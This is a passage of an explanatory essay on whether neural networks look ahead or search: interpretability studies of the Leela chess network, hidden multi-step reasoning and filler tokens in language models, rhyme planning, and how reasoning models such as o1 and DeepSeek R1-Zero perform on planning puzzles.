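| 1 1 2 3 4 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 1 1 2 3 3 | The solver lands where the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The same ranking applies to the third, fifth and seventh plies. The layer-12 head can also carry information back from the fifth and seventh plies, mostly when the opponent has just made a capture like the one in the first row. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances ahead. This is some evidence that the network has not memorised a separate pattern for each length of combination, although the mechanism works mostly in one kind of exchange. Another head in the same layer matters more in longer lines that do not end in checkmate.

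The seventh ply appears to be near the limit. A probe found the landing square of that move only occasionally, though more often than in a network with random weights. Reaching this depth is consistent with the limits on storing a full tree, because a forced line has only one position per ply.

Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles where the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square where the third ply of one line lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The third ply of each line therefore helps to support that line's first move.

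This comes closer to search, because the network represents two continuations and picks one. But the move probabilities must add up to one, so weakening B automatically favours A. The network may therefore just be picking the higher of two scores it computed separately. Minimax also ends by picking the highest score, so this could still count as search if each score came from evaluating its own line. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot show whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

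*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* looks more broadly at how a network handles alternatives, using the newer BT4 network. The researchers split each layer's computation into many features, most of which are inactive at any given time. One feature, for example, marks squares that an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, though this is well above the 0.17% expected by chance.

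BT4 therefore evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel, which fits how it scores each move from two squares. A network that judged every move by familiar patterns could do the same, so parallel evaluation, though useful for search, does not show that BT4 follows each move into later positions.

In one position from the study, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, a move that a one-ply search would identify as mate. BT4 gave it a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The network's features did contain relevant information, because copying the signal for "defended by an enemy rook" onto h7 reduced the mating move's probability to 9.3%. The researchers traced the original low probability to White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. When they removed that pawn, the probability of the mating move rose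 to 91.7%.

### What each layer would play

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses the logit lens to see which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if it stopped early. The method switches off everything the later layers add and passes the intermediate vectors to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives one player for each layer, and the paper reports a tournament between these players. The layers are numbered from 0.

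| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, only the encoded board | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14, the full network | 2268 |

Layers 6 to 11 together add only 124 points, while the last three layers add 1,151. The type of move the network favours also changes from layer to layer. In one mate-in-two position, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured a check, layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move, and only the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice.

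The middle layers may do useful work even though playing strength rises slowly across them. In the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied, the network holds important information around layer 10 at the landing square of the third ply, where it cannot directly affect the score of the first move. Strength begins to rise quickly at layer 12, which contains the head that carries this information back to the first move.

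Better play also seems to rely on later layers in a different kind of network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines an eight-layer network from the Maia family, which predicts human moves. When the researchers raised its skill setting, the layers that most influenced knight forks were later in the network. However, a fork is a single move that attacks two valuable pieces, so recognising one does not require following a long sequence of moves.

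### Solutions that the last layers discard

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses the term "forgotten puzzles" for puzzles where an intermediate layer ranks the right move first but the full network does not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

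The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these positions, and look-ahead still seemed to be working. The landing square of the third ply was still unusually important, and a probe could find it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the single weight in the layer-12 head still mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

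The network may have forgotten these solutions because its late layers favor safer play. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. To measure this tendency, the researchers used parts of an old Stockfish evaluation function that score things such as king safety and threats. The late layers gave more weight than earlier layers to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

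They then shifted the network's internal values at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence that learned caution contributes to the errors. But the same change also solved about a third of the puzzles in another set that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general preference for aggressive moves, which are right more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, rather than from recovering answers the network had already found.

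The caution is useful overall, since the final layer adds about 600 Elo points even though it discards some correct sacrifices. The training method does not itself favor the wrong moves. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average. The network has probably learned a preference that suits most positions and also applies it in the rare ones where it is wrong. The causal tests cover only one network, and the researchers do not know in detail how it implements this preference.

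The network's own value output could correct most of these errors. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. This helps explain why, as Jenner and colleagues note, such networks play better when a program tries every legal move and compares the resulting values. The program evaluates each resulting position in a separate pass, including positions that a single pass may not have examined properly.

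### The case for pattern recognition

In online discussion of Jenner and colleagues' work, one critic argued that the network might simply recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, White controls g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. Further training would add exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

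Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would make it play worse too. The critic therefore thought these methods could not separate pattern recognition from look-ahead, even in principle. On this view, the test is whether the network can handle new combinations. A program that plays through the moves would detect the bishop's block even if no training game had contained it, but a network that relied on patterns would miss it.

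Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A network might learn about the bishop's block for one square, for the whole h-file, for rook checks anywhere on the board, or for every kind of blocked attack. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle of this range, because the same attention heads seem to help in many different positions. Cruz later found that similar mechanisms handle the third, fifth and seventh plies, which supports this view.

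In September 2024, the critic published a test of 1,895 composed chess problems, which rarely resemble positions from games. Each problem had exactly one winning move, and 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. If it had found the mate, its value output should have shown White as almost certain to win. But it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the mates where it chose correctly, compared with 30% where it chose wrongly. The estimate also fell towards zero when White had far fewer pieces, even though White was winning.

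The network found the first move of longer mates more often, which is another reason for doubt, because a player who calculates should find longer mates harder. The critic suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer moves to fit an idea into. In the ordinary puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues used, however, longer mates were harder for BT4.

Jenner replied that many of the composed problems are too hard for the network, so it often finds the first move only because that move looks natural. Jenner's team had tried to avoid such lucky guesses by dropping puzzles that a weak network could solve. The critic had considered the same filter but rejected it because others could then object that the test used only problems chosen to be hard for networks.

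Both choices of puzzles affect the result. Jenner's puzzles were selected so that look-ahead is especially likely and the network is known to succeed, while the critic's are so unusual that any learned evaluation may be unreliable. The critic's test is good evidence that a correct first move does not prove the network has found the mate, but it is weaker evidence about the puzzles in the original study. In the final version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues show that patching the later move's square in those puzzles also lowers the network's estimated chance of winning, so in those puzzles, at least, information about the later move reaches both outputs.

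The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. The critic accepted that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally looks ahead. Jenner found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

The critic also proposed an experiment that might better separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but would remove one tactical pattern from the mate-prediction examples only. If the network could play through its own moves and evaluate the final position, it should still predict mates that use the missing pattern. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow pattern but was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back row.

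### Patterns, look-ahead and search

The disagreement is partly about what "look-ahead" means. The critic reserves the term for a general procedure that plays through moves and examines the result. A broader definition is the use of information about future states, even along a single line. A pattern that detects whether the rook can reach h4 after the knight move meets this broader definition, and the patching and ablation results are strong evidence of such look-ahead in some tactical positions. The probe adds support but would not be enough by itself.

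Chess networks probably still rely mostly on amortised evaluation in ordinary play. Look-ahead mechanisms seem rarer in random positions, and a learned preference for safety can outweigh a winning line that the network has represented. The missed mate in one shows that an irrelevant pawn can also change the network's judgement of a move whose result is certain.

The evidence for search is weaker. Cruz's puzzles with two good lines and the unpublished test with two mating moves suggest that the network can represent more than one continuation and favour the better one. That may be a very small search, but neither experiment shows that the network generates and evaluates the positions along each line.

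These experiments also do not test how the network handles a choice of replies, which is essential to minimax. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles in which the reply was obvious, and Cruz found no group of puzzles in which patching a separate reply square had a significant direct effect. A network could pass all these tests by following one or two forced lines, without comparing replies.

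There is even less evidence for search in Nwadike and colleagues' strict sense, in which earlier results determine what to examine next. No one has shown Leela's network rejecting one line and then turning to another within a single pass. The evidence is better for the Sokoban networks with repeated layers, which researchers have seen replace a bad plan with a new one.

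## What language models can work out before writing anything

The methods used on Leela's network require access to a network's internal values, which developers don't release for models such as GPT and Claude. Outsiders can still learn something by making a model answer without writing anything first. The model then has to compute its answer in the forward pass that reads the question, plus a few more passes if the answer is several tokens long.

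### Picking the best candidate

Alex Mallen tried this in 2024 with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each problem listed several candidates, each with a place number and a shuffled list of digits. A candidate's value was the digit at that place in its list, counting from 0, and the model had to name the candidate with the highest value.

| Candidate | Place | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
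| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The answer here is C. The problem supplies the candidates, so it tests only the evaluating and comparing parts of search.

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo both did best when they could explain their reasoning before answering. When the instructions came before the list and the models could reply only with a letter, GPT-4-turbo had some success and GPT-3.5-turbo had none. Both failed when the list came before the instructions.

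The order of the instructions and the list of candidates matters because a position cannot use tokens that come after it. If the instructions come first, the model can compute each candidate's value at the tokens where that candidate appears, and the last position only has to find the highest. If the list comes first, the model processes every candidate without information about what to compute, and scoring them all together at the end would take a separate copy of the evaluating circuit for each candidate.

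Mallen's control test weakens this explanation. GPT-4-turbo had nearly as much trouble looking up the value when it was given a single candidate with the instructions after it. Its failure on the full problem may therefore come from the lookup rather than from having to evaluate several candidates at once. Mallen also ran the experiment and wrote it up in a day, with little tuning of the prompts, so the results are better evidence of the differences between the versions than of the best these models could do.

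A simple remedy is to give the model the whole prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy can draw on the instructions wherever they appeared in the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on popular models told not to reason. Repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests and made none worse. It made little difference when the models could reason, and models trained to reason often repeat parts of the request anyway.

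### Arithmetic and chains of facts

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on evaluating nested expressions with five to seven operations, similar to ((7 − 2) × 3 + 4) × 2 but longer. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer either immediately or after a filler sequence that counted from 1 to 100. The table shows results for seven of the models.

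| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

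For the models marked with an asterisk, the researchers could not write the start of the reply themselves, which may have skewed the sample of answers. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of these models, so its 30-point gain is unreliable. The researchers also warn against using the table to rank the models, because they had no control over how each provider ran them.

Qwen3.5 is almost perfect at multiplication but gets fewer than one in five nested expressions right, while GPT-5.5 can do both. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products of single digits, which a network can compute in parallel and then add up. In a nested expression, each operation needs the result of the one inside it. Qwen3.5's results are consistent with a network that is wide enough to do many calculations at once but has trouble with long chains of steps, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

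Questions that combine two facts need a shorter chain of steps. Naming the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* calls for identifying John Lennon and then his wife. But a model may answer correctly without taking both steps if the two facts appeared together in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by training models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models, which included GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance.

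Storing the facts in the wrong order across layers may contribute to the failure, but it could not alone reduce accuracy to chance. If the network stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, it finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Facts spread at random, however, would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of a Llama model and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed.

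Yet the models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine one invented fact with one from their original training. Models can therefore take two steps, but this ability depends on how they learned the facts. Longer chains are harder. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, Ryan Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of questions with three linked facts, and 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

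### What filler tokens do

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported that filler tokens did not help older models such as GPT-3, and the small transformers that Pfau and colleagues tested needed special training to use them. In 2025, Greenblatt's tests showed that recent models benefit from filler without special training, and that repeating the question can work as filler.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, filler produced the largest gains on small systems of equations. In a shortened example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. Starting from 51, it has to work out 102, then 81, then 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

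Both models have public weights, so the researchers could use the logit lens to see which number each vector pointed to at each layer. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed the values at the answer position, with earlier values in earlier layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions without adding sequential steps, which agrees with the theorems on filler tokens. However, the researchers made this comparison by eye and on a single task.

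The model also uses what it stores at the dots. The researchers took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, and copied the internal values at the dots from one problem to the other. This moved the first problem's answer from 236th to 15th in the second problem's ranking of all possible tokens, though the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. When the model wrongly answered questions that asked for the sum of two facts, both facts tended to be present at the dots but their sum did not.

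Filler can improve a model's answers even when the model cannot use it to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from receiving any information about the question, and the model Qwen3-235B still did better at multiplication when it had no solved examples. The effect also depends on the type of filler, and the types that hurt this model most without examples helped it most with ten. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), which tested smaller open models, the best type and amount also varied from model to model.

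Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler might let a model explore several candidate answers in one pass, which would be a form of search. They base this on an experiment in which training with filler made a model more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but hardly more likely to get a single attempt right. They acknowledge that more varied answers would be enough to explain this result.

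### Chess from a list of moves

Language models can also play chess by continuing the written record of a game. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800 Elo this way, without writing any analysis. Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that a much smaller model could learn to play this way too. The model had eight layers and 50 million parameters, and was trained only to predict the next character in records of games. It played at about 1300 after a day of training on four graphics cards, and at 1500 after a few more days. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game had reached a sequence of moves absent from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying stored games.

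*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630, against about 1750 for GPT-3.5. Karvonen's model scored 1301 overall but 2000 when it played White. A strong engine always played White in its training games, so the model had learned to continue games in which White plays better. A low rating may therefore partly reflect the games a model imitates.

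General chat models did much worse. Nearly all of them played terribly in experiments by the blogger Dynomight, which Willison (2024) describes in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only the reasoning model o3 exceeded the average chess.com user's rating of about 611. By October 2026, general models using high reasoning effort had ratings of up to roughly 2200 on the Lichess scale in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026).

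A language model that plays chess badly may still be able to look ahead, because it must first work out where the pieces are and can go wrong there. Suppose the game record gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches, and contains the moves g1–f3, f3–e5 and e5–c6. To know what stands on c6, the model must trace the piece back through e5 and f3 to g1, where one of White's knights began. In longer games, it may have to trace a piece through more moves. Standard notation helps by naming the piece, as in Nc6, but usually leaves out the square it came from, so the model must work out which knight moved before it knows which square is now empty.

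Karvonen's model can make a legal move 80 turns into a game, so it can't be using one of its eight layers for each move. It may combine moves in parallel, or look up the last move that affected each square. A probe recovered the contents of 99.2% of squares from the model's internal values. A reader pointed out that this could mean only about half of the boards were entirely right. If the errors fall on squares independently, about 60% of boards would be.

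Misplacing one piece can make any later calculation wrong. A GPT-2 model tested in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* lost every game against the weakest Stockfish setting because it kept making illegal moves. *ChessQA* (2025) cites a separate benchmark in which models fail to turn the move lists of long games into boards. Dynomight found that GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when it saw three examples and repeated all the earlier moves before choosing its own. Repeating the moves gives the model another chance to reconstruct the board, though it adds no chess knowledge.

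Nobody has shown that these models search for their moves. Karvonen suggested looking for an internal tree search but did not look for one. A rating of 1800 or even 2630 is compatible with amortised evaluation, as it was for networks that receive the board directly.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Verse provides better evidence of look-ahead. Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write a rhyming line word by word, without much forethought.

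These features affected what the model wrote. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and the words before it changed to fit. These interventions worked only at the line break, which suggests that the model chooses the final word there. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

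This is look-ahead, since a word that the model has not yet written shapes the words before it. Inserting a different planned word is also the kind of test that Jenner's team lacked for chess. But no one has shown that the model searched by working out a line for each of its two candidate words and comparing them. It may have picked the word that fitted the first line best.

Other models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest could reliably continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires representing "accountant" before writing it. Changing the rhyme features at the end of a first line often changed the rhyme that the larger models produced, but the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026),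 signs of a planned rhyme at the line break appeared only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Size is not the only factor. In *What's the plan?* (2026), intervening at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

Models also seem to look only a short way ahead in written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal values. For the next two tokens, the top five guesses included the right token more than half the time. Predictions further ahead worked only on tasks with a regular pattern.

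### More steps or better shortcuts

Newer models can work out more before they write. GPT-5.5 solves nearly all the nested expressions that GPT-5.2 mostly got wrong, and filler now helps models where it previously had no effect. These gains could come from longer chains of steps, or from better knowledge and more reliable shortcuts with chains of the same length.

*The Depth Ceiling* separates the two better than arithmetic does. It uses star graphs like Bachmann and Nagarajan's, in which the model has to name only the first node on the branch that ends at the goal. The paper counts a branch length as solved if the model does significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a lenient test.

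| Model | Preparation | Longest branch solved |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained only on this task | 3 nodes |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Extra training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Extra training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches, even at a length of three, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly. Size therefore helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. Without examples, GPT-5.4 got only one step further than GPT-4o.

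The models seem to carry out real steps within these limits. When branches were longer than those it was trained on, Qwen 2.5-7B usually named a node on the right branch but too far along it. This would happen if it worked backwards from the goal and ran out of steps.

The number of layers is probably not what limits these models. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network handled look-aheads of 20 after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. In *The Depth Ceiling*, each model trained on only one branch length. Models trained on branches of five nodes could handle up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. When the models learned to write out the path backwards, they needed only 20 training updates to learn 20-step paths.

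GPT-5.5's arithmetic fits the other results fairly well, since its expressions have five to seven operations, about as many as the steps GPT-5.4 managed on graphs. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers but carries out four operations in the equations. These models therefore use far fewer dependent steps than their layers would seem to allow. Most of the recent growth seems to come from more reliable execution of short chains, more width and better-stored facts. The number of steps has also grown, but slowly on the one task that measures it directly. The evidence from that task stops at GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and later models may manage more steps.

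## What o1 and later reasoning models show

Language models that answer immediately seem to manage only a handful of reasoning steps when each step depends on the last. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and tests of these models show how much this helps.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which gives few technical details. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes whatever led to good results more likely. OpenAI reports that this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the first one failed. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. Both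 charts in the announcement show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the amount of computation.

The best-known result is from AIME 2024, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States.

| Model | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One attempt | 12% (9.3% in an appendix) |
| o1 | One attempt | 74% |
| o1 | Most common answer in 64 attempts | 83% |
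| o1 | Best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

Only the 74% result measures the performance of a single chain of thought. For the 93% result, a procedure outside the model scored 1,000 complete solutions and picked the best, which is a search in the loose sense. Outside selection also helped in programming. A version of o1 with extra training scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, with 10,000.

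OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so outsiders had to guess how it worked. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) speculated that o1 might try out and score several continuations while answering, much as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did with moves. *o1 a technical primer* argues instead that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, and that reinforcement learning made it better at searching within its own text. Four months after o1 was announced, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning without explicit search was enough to match o1's 74%.

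### How rewarding answers can produce backtracking

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an experimental model called R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text, and asked it to write out its reasoning and then an answer. A program checked the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model also earned a reward for keeping to the required format, but none for the quality of its reasoning. It had no worked examples to imitate at this stage.

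The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Training then compared the reward *r* of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Tokens in attempts with a positive advantage became more likely, and tokens in the others became less likely.

This can teach a model to check its work, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that eight of the 16 attempts include a check and eight don't. Five of the checked attempts are right, but only two of the unchecked ones are. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is 7/16, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.13 and each wrong one about −0.88. The advantages add up to about +3 for the checked attempts and −3 for the unchecked ones. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though checking itself earns no reward. Going back after a failed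 step can become more common in the same way, if it sometimes leads to a right answer. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. In one answer, an intermediate version of the model squares both sides of an equation twice, gets an awkward fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

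These habits had a basis in the model's earlier training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. It could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones. The experiment is strong evidence that a reward for final answers can make checking and backtracking common and useful, but weaker evidence that it can create them from nothing.

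Even under Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition, a chain of thought is a search if it tries one approach, finds that it fails, tries another and stops once the answer passes a check. No outside program stores the tree or decides what to try next, and nothing ensures that the model covers every branch or keeps track of which ones it has ruled out.

### More steps with the same layers

Reinforcement learning left the network's depth unchanged. Every forward pass of R1-Zero still goes through DeepSeek-V3's 60 or so layers, and the extra serial steps come from the tokens it writes. Generating an answer of 65,536 tokens can involve about 3.9 million layers applied in sequence. The text also serves as an external memory that the model can consult thousands of tokens later. The success of o1 is therefore consistent with the argument from a fixed number of layers, which applies only to a single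 pass.

These chains are still tiny compared with an engine's search. At 64 tokens per board, 65,536 tokens can hold 1,024 boards. Stockfish 18 searches that many positions in about two microseconds on the fastest hardware.

A thousand well-chosen positions can nevertheless support strong play. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* gives ratings on the Lichess scale for Stockfish when it may examine only a few positions per move:

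| Positions per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1978 |
| 100 | 2085 |
| 1,000 | 2597 |
| 3,000 | 2838 |

The same study rates OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 with high reasoning effort, about level with Stockfish at 100 positions. Writing out 100 boards would take only 6,400 tokens, so the length of the chain probably isn't what limits the model. It more likely loses strength by examining the wrong lines, misplacing pieces or misjudging the positions it reaches.

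### Planning with blocks

Planning puzzles test search without requiring knowledge of chess. Valmeekam and colleagues used PlanBench, a set of tests in which a model has to list the actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, it rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The researchers also disguised the problems by giving objects and actions misleading or random names.

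| Problems with three to five blocks | Best earlier language model | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 62.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Misleading names | 4.3% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random names | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, took 0.12 seconds per problem. The early version of o1, o1-preview, took 40 seconds on problems with ordinary names and up to 111 seconds on problems with random names.

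The improvement over earlier models is large, but o1-preview scored lower on the disguised problems. Changing the names in a problem makes no difference to a search program, so the drop shows that o1-preview depended partly on the familiar meanings of words such as "stack".

The o1-preview model also had trouble with longer plans. On 110 problems with six to 20 blocks, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those needing fewer than 28 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, o1-preview recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54, though a careful check would have shown that each of those plans failed.

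### Long puzzles and tight puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a more pessimistic study, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually larger. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their token limits.

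The best-known puzzle in the study is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. They did no better when the prompt included the algorithm to follow.

Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted those cases as failures. This objection is correct, though the models also failed on smaller puzzles that do have solutions.

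The other objection concerned output length. At 10 tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks no longer fits in 64,000 tokens, and some models stopped early and wrote that the list would be too long. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, although the test included few trials.

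A small, steady error rate could also look like a collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. This is the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets 99% of its moves right:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 in the puzzle with twelve disks, even though it got more than 100 moves into the one with ten.

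To separate these explanations, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at about eight disks, so the length of a single reply cannot be the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together struggled with as few as four disks. They seldom broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

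Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated River Crossing with only solvable puzzles. When the boat held four, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where it also used the most tokens. The larger boat allows a simple routine that works for any number of pairs. With the smaller boat, few sequences of moves are safe, so the model has to search for one.

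The Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, hardly tests search, because a simple rule determines every move. Failing at it shows that a model makes mistakes when it carries out a long procedure. Such mistakes also matter for search, since one wrong move can make every later position wrong, but they are not evidence that a model cannot consider alternatives.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, giving both the same total number of tokens. The ordinary versions could use their tokens on many separate attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better on medium ones, and both failed on the hardest. The result on medium puzzles fits Mirtaheri and colleagues' finding that one long chain of reasoning can solve problems that many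 short ones cannot.

### Newer models on planning problems

Planning results have improved greatly since then. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% over four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised. On its own, GPT-5.4 did less well on the same problems, and much worse than when it was part of a system built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems.

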